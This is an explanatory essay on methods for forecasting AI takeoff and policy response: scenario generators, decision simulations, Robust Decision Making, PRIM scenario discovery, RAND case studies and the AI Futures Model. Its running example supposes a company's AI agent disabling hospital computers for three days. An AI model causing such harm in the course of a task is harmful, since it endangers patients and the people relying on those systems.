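# Scenario Generation and Decision Simulation in Forecasting the Course of AI

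## What the two approaches are

Most attempts to forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict either takeoff or policy response. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how fast it would be. Policy response is what governments and AI companies do in reaction to AI progress or to an AI incident. No takeoff has happened yet, and the record of policy responses to AI incidents is short, so forecasters have little history to base their forecasts on.

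A scenario generator is a model or procedure that produces many futures by varying assumptions. A decision simulation is a model or exercise that produces a future by working out, step by step, what each actor would choose given what the others do. The two differ, for example, in how they would forecast what follows if an AI agent belonging to a large company disabled the computers of several hospitals for three days.

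### Why a single probability struggles

The usual answer is a number, such as a 20 per cent chance that the government orders a halt to the training of the most capable models within six months. A number works for tomorrow's rain because the forecaster has thousands of similar days to learn from. The hospital case, however, is one of deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the outcomes.

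The hospital case has all of these. Some analysts think public anger drives regulation, and others think rivalry with a foreign power does, so a government will protect its companies whatever harm they cause. Analysts who share a model may still disagree about how likely the company is to hide the cause for a month. The parties also disagree about whether a halt is a success or an expensive mistake.

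Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a halt is 60 per cent if the public-anger model is right and 5 per cent if the rivalry model is right. A forecaster who gives the anger model a weight of *w* then puts the chance of a halt at 0.60*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*). This is 16 per cent if *w* is 0.2 and 49 per cent if *w* is 0.8. Nearly all of the difference between two forecasters comes from *w*, and neither has a run of past cases from which to estimate it. The single number also omits the most useful thing they know, that a halt is either likely or very unlikely depending on one fact about politics.

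*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models drafted and people directed and checked. It notes that forecasters of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, have no resolved forecasts to calibrate on. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Between two expert surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the framing of the question alone can shift an answer by ten to 15 years. The review also notes that a forecast of 20 per cent gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that probability, which is what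 a health minister with hospitals offline needs to know.

Probabilities still have some value here. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and capital investment have real predictive value. And if an analyst declines to give odds, readers will supply their own, probably with less knowledge. The argument for the alternatives is only that, when people disagree about the model itself, it helps to see what follows from each model before averaging them.

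### Assumptions varied, choices worked out

An analyst with a scenario generator would start on the hospital case by listing what she does not know: how many patients came to harm, how soon the cause came out, whether the nearest rival company is three or eighteen months behind, how much AI research the systems already do, how long regulators take to act, and how long a halt lasts. She gives each item a range and has a computer draw thousands of combinations. A model turns each combination into an outcome, such as the date when AI research no longer needs people. Each result is a scenario, one internally consistent account of how the future could go, and the whole set is the ensemble. She might find that a three-month halt barely moves the date unless the rival halts as well. But the length of the halt was drawn from the analyst's range, and nobody in the model decided on it.

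In a decision simulation, players make the decisions. The organiser describes the incident in a briefing and assigns roles: the company's chief executive, the head of a rival company, the health minister, a national security adviser. The players may be people or language-model players, which are large language models prompted to act as a person, company or government. In the simplest versions they are equations. The chief executive might offer to stop training for two weeks, while the rival sees this, says nothing and carries on. The minister must then choose between accepting the offer and ordering both companies to stop. The players' moves determine the ending, but the conditions set in the briefing, including how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving, usually stay fixed.

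The two approaches differ in whether they vary assumptions or work out choices. Both can include decisions. A three-month halt, for example, is an assumption if the analyst enters it as an input, but a result if players arrive at it by responding to one another.

This gives some reason to expect scenario generators to leave out changes in decisions, and decision simulations to leave out changes in the technology, because their builders tend to hold those things fixed. The definitions do not require this, so each model should be checked separately.

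Where forecasters hold either takeoff or policy response fixed while studying the other, it matters because the two depend on each other. Suppose takeoff lasts *T* months if nobody interferes, governments need *D* months to act, and their action adds *P* months. If *D* is smaller than *T*, takeoff lasts *T* + *P*. If *D* is larger, governments act too late and takeoff lasts *T*. An analyst who leaves governments out of a scenario generator has set *P* to zero, so her forecast holds only if nobody slows progress on purpose. An organiser who writes *T* into a simulation's briefing learns something about *D* and *P*, but only for that *T*. Officials who can see AI improving every month may rush or freeze in ways that officials facing a ten-year takeoff would not. Neither the analyst nor the organiser can simply take the missing number from the other's forecast, because that number changes with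 the condition assumed.

### Bankes's distinction

This distinction is easy to confuse with one that Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, drew between two uses of models in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). A consolidative model combines what is known into one stand-in for the real system, so that users can treat its output as a prediction. Researchers use an exploratory model to see how conclusions change across many plausible assumptions, without settling on a single best answer.

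Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) makes the argument at more length, using "predictive" for what was later called "consolidative". In a fable in the paper, the American Joint Chiefs commission the ultimate combat simulation, and the best experts put in every factor that might matter. The program has several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs set before each run, so its operators manage only a few runs. Then somebody finds that a small change in input swings the outcome, which embarrasses officials who have justified multi-million-dollar purchases by comparing runs. The project eventually fails because of its size, and work begins on a successor.

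For Bankes, the problem is that the program's predictions can't be checked against experiment, not that the program is large. Digital wind tunnels and the codes that simulate nuclear explosions are also very large, but they work because their builders can make that check. Nobody can run repeated experiments on a third world war, so adding detail to a model of one makes it look more realistic without making it more accurate. The same is true of models of AI takeoff, at least until a takeoff has happened.

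When nobody can check a model, Bankes proposes treating each run as a computational experiment, which yields information about the model and not about the world, and then looking for conclusions that hold across all the plausible models. In the hospital case, suppose that a halt ordered more than nine months after the incident comes too late under both the public-anger model and the rivalry model. The minister can use that finding without settling *w*. She might then look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures even if it is best in few of them. Robust Decision Making, a method that Bankes helped to develop, is a procedure for finding such policies. For Bankes the exercise produces an argument, and the computer is a "dynamic blackboard" for working it out, so the argument is no more persuasive for having been developed on a computer.

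A weakness of this approach, which Bankes acknowledges, is that the space of plausible models is generally infinite, so someone has to use judgement to choose which ones to run. Running only the ends of each range is not safe, because the results of a model with sharp thresholds can change abruptly somewhere in the middle. In practice, a conclusion said to hold "across all plausible models" has been tested only on the ones somebody thought to try.

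Both families can be used in a consolidative or an exploratory way. The analyst with the generator uses it consolidatively if she reports the median date from her thousands of runs as her forecast, and exploratively if she searches the same runs for the inputs that reverse her conclusion. Similarly, an organiser can run the hospital crisis once and present the ending as what would happen, or he can rerun it with a licensing law in force, then without a foreign rival, and see which change alters the minister's decision. One reason to prefer rerunning it is that many simulated actors responding to one another form a complex adaptive system, and, as Bankes observed in *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems* (2002), no model simpler than such a system can predict its behaviour in detail.

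The newest simulations, which use language models as the actors, may make exploration less likely. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, compares them with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. A user could change the threshold, run the model again and discover that even mild preferences produce segregation. With the newer simulations, the user describes a situation, reads a fluent reply and judges whether it sounds right. Users tend to stop comparing results systematically across conditions and instead consult the simulation for answers. This is a position paper and includes no experiment with policymakers, so the strength of the effect is unknown. The worry is still plausible, because a user who gets a well-written answer from a simulated minister may not think to run the case again.

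### Three hard cases

A Monte Carlo forecast draws random values for a model's inputs, computes the result and repeats this thousands of times. Even with a single model, it is a generator, because its assumptions vary from run to run. It remains one even if some runs include a government halt that occurs with a probability of 10 per cent, because the halt is drawn at random rather than worked out as a choice. Most such forecasts are consolidative in use, though, because the inputs vary but the equations do not, so all the runs reflect one view of how the world works. A forecaster who believes only the rivalry model will get a smooth curve that leaves out the public-anger model entirely.

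One role-play repeated fifty times is a decision simulation if all fifty groups read the same briefing. It yields many futures, as an ensemble does, but they differ only because the players chose differently. If 30 of the 50 runs end in a halt, sampling error alone means the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent, and that rate applies only to this briefing and this kind of player. More repetitions cannot show what would have happened if the AI had been twice as capable. If the organiser changes the briefing between groups, or deliberately casts a more hawkish minister, the assumptions vary as well, and the exercise becomes a scenario generator that includes a decision simulation.

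A written story is harder to classify when its authors ran wargames before writing it. The story is a scenario, though not an ensemble, and a reader usually cannot tell which turns came from players and which from the authors' sense of what was plausible. Because the definitions apply to procedures, the classification depends on how each decision in the story was made. If players made it in response to one another and the authors kept it, that part of the story reports a decision simulation. If the authors overruled the players for the sake of the plot, the decision is an assumption like any other.

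A single story is also unlikely to get a whole sequence of events right. If it depends on ten events, each with a 60 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 0.6 per cent. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with the board game Othello. A player has experts work out the opponent's most likely moves, plans the entire game around them, and then meets a less likely reply to the opening move. A story can still be worth reading for the mechanisms it describes, but it is not a reliable prediction of the sequence.

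### What would count as failure

Validation means checking a model against something outside it, such as past events, later events or the behaviour of real people. Modellers disagree about what the check should establish. *Practice and perspectives in the validation of resource management models* (Eker, Rovenskaya and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 164 people who build or use models, mostly for questions of environment and resources. Usefulness was the most important criterion of validity for 79 per cent, and 67 per cent said the same of faithful representation of reality, so a good many agreed with both. Of the respondents, 41 per cent took reproduction of past data as strong evidence that a model would project the future accurately, and 33 per cent did not. The doubters have a good argument, because several different models can fit the same past data and then give different projections.

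A decision simulation has failed if the real actors, in the situation that the briefing described, choose differently from the players. If the players faced an AI that improved slowly and the real minister faces one that improves fast, a mismatch shows little about whether the players understood ministers. One case will not settle much anyway. If a simulation gave a halt in 70 per cent of its runs, about three in ten real cases should end without a halt even if the simulation is accurate. A fair test needs a collection of real decisions whose outcomes the players did not know. Officials who have taken part in an exercise may also handle the real incident differently because of it, which makes the test harder to interpret.

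That standard does not suit a scenario generator, at least in exploratory use. Its user expects most of the futures in the ensemble not to happen, so a run that doesn't match reality is not a fault. Eker and colleagues therefore give representational accuracy a smaller role in exploratory work, although they found that checks against data prevail in published scenario studies too. A generator has failed when reality falls outside the whole ensemble. If regulators take at least six months to act in every simulated future but actually act in nine days, the ranges or the model were wrong.

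That test alone is too easy to pass. An ensemble in which takeoff lasts anywhere from a week to a century will almost certainly contain the truth, but it will help nobody. A generator therefore also fails if the people who use it decide no better than they would have without it. The minister, for example, might see thousands of futures and still sign the plan she already had. This standard is more demanding and harder to apply, because she decides only once and nobody can see how well she would have done without the ensemble.

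## Testing a policy against thousands of generated futures

Robust Decision Making (RDM) uses a scenario generator to test a proposed policy. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others developed it at RAND, where analysts had argued throughout the 1980s about what computer models of combat were good for. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and Britain sent a task force, the sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. RDM's developers would answer that a model too poor to predict the winner might still have helped the British decide which forces to bring.

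### From a question to a table of regrets

Analysts and decision-makers first meet to sort the problem into four lists, known as XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which the participants don't control, and L for policy levers, the actions available. R stands for relationships, usually a computer model that links actions to consequences, and M for measures of performance. In the hospital case, X would include how far the rival company is behind, L would include a halt to training or a licensing law, and M might combine harm to patients with research lost. R would be the hardest to supply, because the model has to estimate how a halt of a given length would affect both measures.

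The analysts then run every policy in every future, so three policies and 1,000 futures need 3,000 runs. They attach no probabilities to the futures at this stage. They also need a fair way to compare scores, because some futures are bad whatever the minister does. One common way is to compute regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a future and what the best available policy would have achieved in the same future. If *u*(*s*, *f*) is the score of policy *s* in future *f*, then

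regret(*s*, *f*) = max over all policies *s*′ of *u*(*s*′, *f*) − *u*(*s*, *f*).

The table below gives invented scores out of 100 for the minister's options in three futures, with the regret after each score.

| Policy | Rival ignores a halt | Rival joins a halt | Rival is far behind | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 60, regret 0 | 30, regret 60 | 20, regret 60 | 60 |
| Three-month halt | 10, regret 50 | 90, regret 0 | 80, regret 0 | 50 |
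| Licensing law | 50, regret 10 | 70, regret 20 | 55, regret 25 | 25 |

The licensing law is not the best policy in any of the three futures, but it never scores more than 25 points below the best. A minister who wants to keep her largest regret small would choose it. If she instead averaged the scores, weighting the futures equally, she would choose the halt, which averages 60 to the licensing law's 58. RDM studies more often count the futures in which a policy's regret does not exceed some threshold. With a threshold of 25, the licensing law passes in all three futures and the halt in two. With a threshold of 5, the licensing law passes in none and the halt still passes in two. Which policy counts as "robust" therefore depends on the criterion, and RDM analysts often leave the choice of criterion to the people deciding.

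The analysts then look for the futures in which the leading policy fails and show them to the minister. She revises the policy or adds a new one, and they run everything again. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis backward, because it begins with a plan and ends with the assumptions the plan depends on.

### Describing the failures

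A list of several hundred failed runs is no use to a minister until somebody can say what the runs have in common. Scenario discovery uses a search algorithm, usually the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), to find a short description of them.

PRIM treats each future as a point in a space with one dimension for every uncertain input. It starts with a box around all the points. At each step it tests cuts of a thin slice, perhaps a tenth of the points, from either end of each input's range, and makes the cut that most raises the share of failures among the remaining points. The method is "patient" because the slices are thin, so one poor cut does little damage. The analyst gets a series of shrinking boxes and picks one, which might be defined as "the rival is less than six months behind, and regulators take more than nine months to act". RDM analysts call such a box a scenario, although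 it contains many separate futures. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) uses the term this way.

Analysts choose among the boxes using three measures that *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) sets out. Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains. Density is the share of futures in the box that are failures. Interpretability is the number of inputs the box restricts, and fewer is better.

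Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and PRIM finds a box of 180 futures that contains 150 of the failures. Coverage is 150/200, or 75 per cent, and density is 150/180, or 83 per cent. The failure rate inside the box is about four times the 20 per cent rate across the whole ensemble. Outside the box, 50 of 820 futures fail, or about 6 per cent. The analyst could keep shrinking the box until it held 100 futures, 98 of them failures. Density would then rise to 98 per cent, but coverage would fall to 49 per cent.

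PRIM gives similar results on real data. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, applies it to data from a published study of energy from biomass, with 882 futures and 89 cases of interest. When PRIM had cut the box as far as it could, the box had 100 per cent density but only 51 per cent coverage, and it restricted six inputs. An earlier box, with four restrictions, had 75 per cent coverage and 77 per cent density. One of those restrictions could easily have arisen by chance, and dropping it left three restricted inputs, with 76 per cent coverage and 72 per cent density. PRIM then failed to find an acceptable second box for the remaining 21 cases, so about a quarter of the 89 cases had no simple description.

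One way to check that a box is more than an accident of the sample is a resampling test, described in Uncertain Futures' online guide *scenario discovery*. The test repeats the search on different samples of the runs to see whether the same inputs come up. In the biomass data, three inputs came up in all ten repetitions, and two others came up in only two.

A more serious limitation is that a PRIM box sets limits on one input at a time, while failure may depend on how two inputs compare. An AI policy, for example, may fail whenever governments take longer to act than takeoff lasts. If both durations range evenly from 0 to 24 months, half of the futures are failures, and they form a triangle on a plot of the two durations. A box that requires governments to take more than 12 months and takeoff to last less than 12 has a density of 100 per cent but a coverage of only 50 per cent. It excludes,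 for instance, the failures in which takeoff lasts six months and governments take eight months to act.

Algorithms that draw slanted boundaries could in principle do better, but *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) reports that one of them did not outperform PRIM or an older tree-based method. A simpler option is to give PRIM the difference between the two durations as an extra input, but the analyst must already suspect that the comparison between them matters.

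### A water plan in southern California

The best-documented uses of RDM are in water management. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing region of southern California. In 2005 it wrote a 25-year plan that relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water and did not consider climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency test the plan, as Lempert, Popper and their colleagues recount.

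RAND's analysts built a model of the region's water and used it to simulate the plan to 2030 in 200 futures. The futures differed in climate, the price of imported water, how well the agency met its targets, and how widely customers adopted water-saving technology. The agency considered the plan a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate in the original plan. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

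Three of the six uncertain inputs accounted for the failures, and only when they occurred together. Rainfall had to fall by at least 10 per cent, the share of rain soaking into the aquifers had to drop by at least 3 per cent, and climate change had to hurt imported supplies more than expected. Managers who had been arguing about whether the climate would change could now ask the narrower question of whether they were willing to bet that this combination would not occur.

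RAND then compared fixed plans with adaptive ones. An adaptive plan consists of actions to take now, trends or events to monitor, called signposts, and further actions to take if a signpost shows trouble. The idea comes from Assumption-Based Planning, a method RAND developed for the US Army after the Cold War. Its users look for a plan's load-bearing assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, and ask which could fail within the plan's lifetime. They can then act to make an assumption less likely to fail, prepare for its failure, or watch for signs of it.

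For the water agency, the signpost was the gap between projected supply and demand. The agency would check the gap every five years and take corrective action if it passed a set threshold. With the same near-term actions as before, this change cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, and that version failed in 25. A fixed plan that included every near-term improvement would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

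This is RAND's account of its own work, and the fall from 120 to 25 happened in RAND's model. The account shows that the plan was fragile under assumptions the agency accepted as plausible, and that the agency changed the plan as a result. The figures don't show whether the region got a better water supply.

### Other people's decisions as inputs

The uncertain inputs in the water case were mostly physical, but Lempert, Popper and their colleagues also describe a case in which the main uncertainty was a political decision. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme, and wanted to know whether it cost taxpayers money.

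The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the scheme cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts did not know what a future Congress would do, so they varied the compensation from 0 to 100 per cent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other inputs, over thousands of runs. The likelihood of an attack costing more than $40 billion and the share of losses that Congress chose to cover mattered most. The scheme saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. If the two agencies had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero, they would have concluded that the scheme saved money.

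RAND learned a good deal by varying Congress's decision, but its model did not predict how Congress would choose or whether that choice would depend on the circumstances.

This omission could be serious for AI. If an analyst draws a rival government's response at random, independently of her own government's policy, the simulated rival is as likely to halt its training after a threat as after an offer of mutual inspection. Her results would understate any advantage the offer has in winning cooperation.

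### Do scenarios change what people choose?

Researchers have rarely tested whether using a scenario generator helps people make better decisions. The few early experiments on scenario planning used students, and two that measured its effect on confidence reached opposite conclusions.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran a controlled comparison in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, with several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many varied strategies, but one group's tool was built around forecasts and the other's around scenarios. According to the project plan, which the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions published under the same title, the forecast version would give best-estimate probabilities and the scenario version would give alternative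 futures. Participants were to learn that scientists disagreed about key facts, such as how many fish people could catch without depleting the stock.

The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the group with scenarios picked robust strategies significantly more often. This seemed to be largely because of the attention they paid to worst-case futures.

This is good evidence that how uncertainty is presented can change people's choices even when they look at the same options, but weaker evidence that scenarios improve those choices. Attention to worst cases helps if they are realistic, but someone could presumably use the same effect to make people too cautious by including an absurd catastrophe among the scenarios. The project plan had also predicted that scenarios would help people design new and better options, but both groups explored alike, which gives that prediction little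 support. Lempert, one of the researchers, had helped to develop RDM. The experiment also concerned an invented fishery, and a health minister under pressure from two companies and a foreign rival may react differently.

### A proposal for AI governance

In her June 2026 LessWrong post with the Othello analogy, Dawn Drescher also proposed that somebody build an RDM model for organisations working on AI governance. She had seen many probabilistic forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, and a growing number of models of AI scenarios, but no computational exploratory modelling. She also thought existing work was too general. It might conclude that freely downloadable models raise the risk of misuse, but a think tank also needs to know whom to call and which draft policy to propose in the two days after China begins a siege of Taiwan.

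Taiwan is her main example of why a few written scenarios are not enough. China might blockade the island to stop chip exports, or invade to seize the factories of TSMC, which makes most advanced chips. TSMC might destroy the factories, defend them or lose them intact. It is also uncertain whether the United States will have stockpiled chips by then, and whether the Dutch government will agree to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. A dozen such questions, with only two or three possible answers each, produce thousands of combinations.

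The cheapest version of Drescher's proposal is free software that would generate tens of thousands of futures, using a package such as the EMA Workbench. Think tanks would adapt it to their own plans, find the clusters of futures in which those plans fail, and prepare a signpost and a response for each cluster. A more ambitious version is a consultancy that builds a tailored model for each client. Drescher would set up a new think tank only as a last resort, since it would duplicate work that others already do well.

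Drescher lists several ways the project could do harm. If many think tanks rely on one base model, they may all miss the same thing, whereas today their mistakes differ. AI companies could use a public model to predict what safety organisations will do, and reach the relevant officials first. A subtle flaw in the software could also lead to bad recommendations. She thinks that coordination between think tanks would reduce the first danger, that it is too early to worry much about the second, and that experts would notice any recommendation bad enough to be catastrophic. The last reply is the least convincing, because a moderately wrong recommendation would look reasonable to experts, and they would have no track record to check it against.

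She wrote that she was not aware of anyone doing this. An earlier series of posts on LessWrong had proposed applying the same methods to AI governance, with simulated governments, companies and users each following their own rules. The series sketched one model of fairness and one of existential risk, which its author described as very rough, but built neither. A project called MTAIR planned to turn a map of the arguments about AI risk into a quantitative model, but mainly to calculate the probabilities of particular outcomes. No working RDM model of AI governance seems to have appeared in public by early October 2026, though a think tank could be running one privately.

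Drescher gave her proposal five stars out of five for tractability because the method is tried and tested in other fields. That seems too generous. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues write in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that practical uptake is still limited even in those fields, partly because the resources are scattered. The cost of building the underlying models also puts RDM out of reach of many organisations. Drescher gave only two stars to the chance that think tanks would find the time to use it.

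### Ranges, structure and late warnings

RDM's critics can say that it hides probabilities without removing them. Suppose a policy fails whenever the rival is less than six months behind. If the analyst draws the rival's lag evenly from 0 to 24 months, the policy fails in a quarter of the futures. If she draws it from 0 to 12, the policy fails in half of them. Only her choice of range has changed, but a reader who sees "fails in half of all futures" will probably take it as a 50 per cent chance of failure. For the same reason, the 120 failures out of 200 in California don't imply a 60 per cent chance of failure.

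The defence is that the edge of the box stays at six months whichever range the analyst uses. She can report that edge and then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be before the minister should change her mind. In the table above, a minister who wants the lowest expected regret should prefer the licensing law to the halt if the chance that the rival ignores a halt is more than about 33 to 38 per cent, depending on how the remaining chance divides between the other two futures. Probability returns to the analysis only at this last step, and the minister only has to judge whether the chance is above or below roughly one third. People who disagree about the exact odds may well agree on that.

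This method works as long as the ranges are wide enough to include the truth. *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections for Regional Water Management* (Groves, Yates and Tebaldi, 2008) produced large sets of possible daily weather that reflected a wide range of climate projections and kept many of the statistical properties of past local weather. Nobody has a comparable record for setting the range of possible lengths of an AI takeoff.

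The model's structure is a harder problem, because every future in the ensemble may share the same mistake. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) demonstrates RDM with a study that shows both how carefully analysts can handle this problem and the limits of that care. The study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the researchers kept only futures that reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. The 1,611 remaining futures still differed by up to a factor of ten in their emissions by the middle of this century. Taxes alone did best where climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. The combination did best elsewhere, and did nearly as well as the best policy where it came second. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for futures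 that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none despite running for most of the time they spent writing the paper.

That is a serious test, but the algorithm could search only the futures that this one model could produce. The researchers had also required that new technology spread no faster than the fastest rate on record. This is sensible for power stations, but in a model of AI, a similar rule would exclude a fast takeoff before the first run, so governments would have time to react in thousands of the generated futures.

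An analyst can reduce the problem by treating the model's structure as one more uncertainty. She could run half the futures with a model in which AI research speeds itself up and half with one in which shortages of chips or data hold it back, then look for policies that do acceptably well in both. This doesn't test the policies against mechanisms that are missing from both models.

The analogy with water planning is weakest for signposts. The water agency could check its signpost every five years because aquifers empty slowly. If an AI takeoff lasts *T* months, the signpost becomes visible after *s* months, and governments then need *D* months to act, the adaptive plan works only if *s* + *D* is less than *T*. For example, if the takeoff lasts 12 months, the signpost becomes visible after four, and a government needs nine to act, its response comes a month too late.

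Drescher concedes that a signpost sensitive enough to give early warning will also give false alarms, and that where everyone has reason to keep their progress secret, the signal may come only when it is already time to act. She therefore proposes preparing for many contingencies, most of which will never happen. If officials already have a bill drafted and the votes counted, *D* might fall from nine months to five. The plan would then work in the 12-month takeoff but still fail in a six-month one.

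The method can at least expose this weakness before anyone relies on the plan. The analyst can include the delays in the signal and the response among her uncertain inputs and see how often the adaptive plan still works. If it fails in most of the fast takeoffs, the minister must choose between accepting that risk and acting now without a signal, much as the water agency could have made all its improvements at the start. Acting now costs more in the futures where takeoff is slow, and people who expect a slow takeoff will probably object to paying for it.

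## The AI Futures Model of takeoff

An analyst testing an AI policy with RDM would have to enter the length of takeoff as a range. The AI Futures Model is meant to calculate that length. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published the model in December 2025 and updated its forecasts in April and August 2026.

The model is a scenario generator, and each of its thousands of runs computes one path from today's AI to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust the resulting medians and percentages using their own judgement and publish them as forecasts, so their use of the model is mostly consolidative. Visitors to its website can also change the inputs and see how the dates change, which is closer to the exploratory modeling Bankes proposed.

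### How one run works

Each run follows the leading AI company. The model's two external inputs are the company's computing power (compute) in each year and the size of its research staff. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training new models, running experiments and running AI coders.

The model measures ability by effective compute, the amount of compute that present-day methods would need to train an equally capable AI. If *C* is training compute and *S* is the efficiency of the software, effective compute is *C* × *S*. The company raises *C* by buying chips and *S* by finding better methods. More capable AI helps find better methods, so increases in *S* help produce further increases.

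Part of the feedback runs through coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at 105 per cent, an odd-looking figure which ensures that AI eventually does all the coding and not just nearly all of it. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, but experiments also use compute. The model combines the two as

X = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

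where *X* is the rate at which the company gets through experiments, *K* is compute for experiments, and *L* is coding labour, both human and artificial. *K* and *L* already include an allowance for diminishing returns. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1, and ρ is slightly below zero, with a median of about −0.15. If *L* grows without limit while *K* stays put, *X* levels off at a^(1/ρ) × K. Even an unlimited supply of free coders would therefore speed up research only so far.

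The rest of the feedback runs through research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In the December version, a human researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The taste of AI rises as a power of effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. If *T* is the average taste of the researchers who remain, human and artificial, then the percentage growth rate of *S* is proportional to

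S^(−β) × T × X.

The term S^(−β) represents ideas becoming harder to find as the software improves. The equation adapts a growth law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same law but makes compute the only input to research, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies the math. Under this assumption, replacing every human researcher with a better AI would not speed up research.

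Three milestones divide each run. An automated coder could replace the company's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the research taste of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs people for AI research. Artificial superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Model estimates general abilities from research abilities, using a conversion it describes as very rough.

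These equations don't determine how much effective compute an automated coder needs. In the December version, the forecasters estimated this amount from time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on coding tasks. The forecasters extrapolated METR's results and guessed what horizon an automated coder would have.

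### One number, two takeoffs

Once AI does all the research, the length of takeoff depends largely on whether AI's ability to find ideas improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In a smaller model that illustrates this, the software level *A* grows at a percentage rate proportional to A^(−b) × R^l, where *R* is research effort. Suppose *R* is proportional to *A* when AI does all the research and compute is fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(l − b), so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(l − b). If *l* is greater than *b*, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

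The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months.

| *l* − *b* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

In the first row, software becomes a thousand times better in about three years, and in the last row this takes about ten. A government that needs four years to pass a law would be too late for the first takeoff but would finish about six years before the end of the second. The first doubling takes six months in both, so nobody could use it to tell them apart. When *l* − *b* is 0.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 46 months, so a modeller has to add a limit on how good software can become.

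In the AI Futures Model, taste takes the place of *l*. Each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of taste. If compute and coding are held constant, successive doublings get faster when *m* is greater than β. This, called a taste-only singularity, occurs in 38 per cent of the runs with Lifland's December parameters. In his median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

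Takeoff can still be quick without the singularity, because the company keeps adding compute. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 per cent chance of doing so in under three years.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, describes a model much closer to the small example. It holds compute fixed, starts when AI has automated AI research, and makes research labour proportional to the level of the software. The results depend on how much progress speeds up at the start, whether it then accelerates or slows, and how far software is from its limits. Davidson's 2023 model included hardware research, rising investment and partial automation. The newer model omits these to treat the period after full automation more carefully.

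Davidson and Houlden estimate the feedback mainly from trends in how much less compute AI needs to reach the same performance. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to use research taste, which they expect to drive any such explosion. Efficiency trends have the advantage of coming from past data, while hardly anyone has measured taste. But taste is closer to the disputed question, and Kokotajlo and Lifland can also include the chips the company would keep buying during a takeoff.

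### Measured inputs and guessed ones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters have measurements of existing models' time horizons. They estimate how fast AI's research taste will improve from historical data on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on various metrics.

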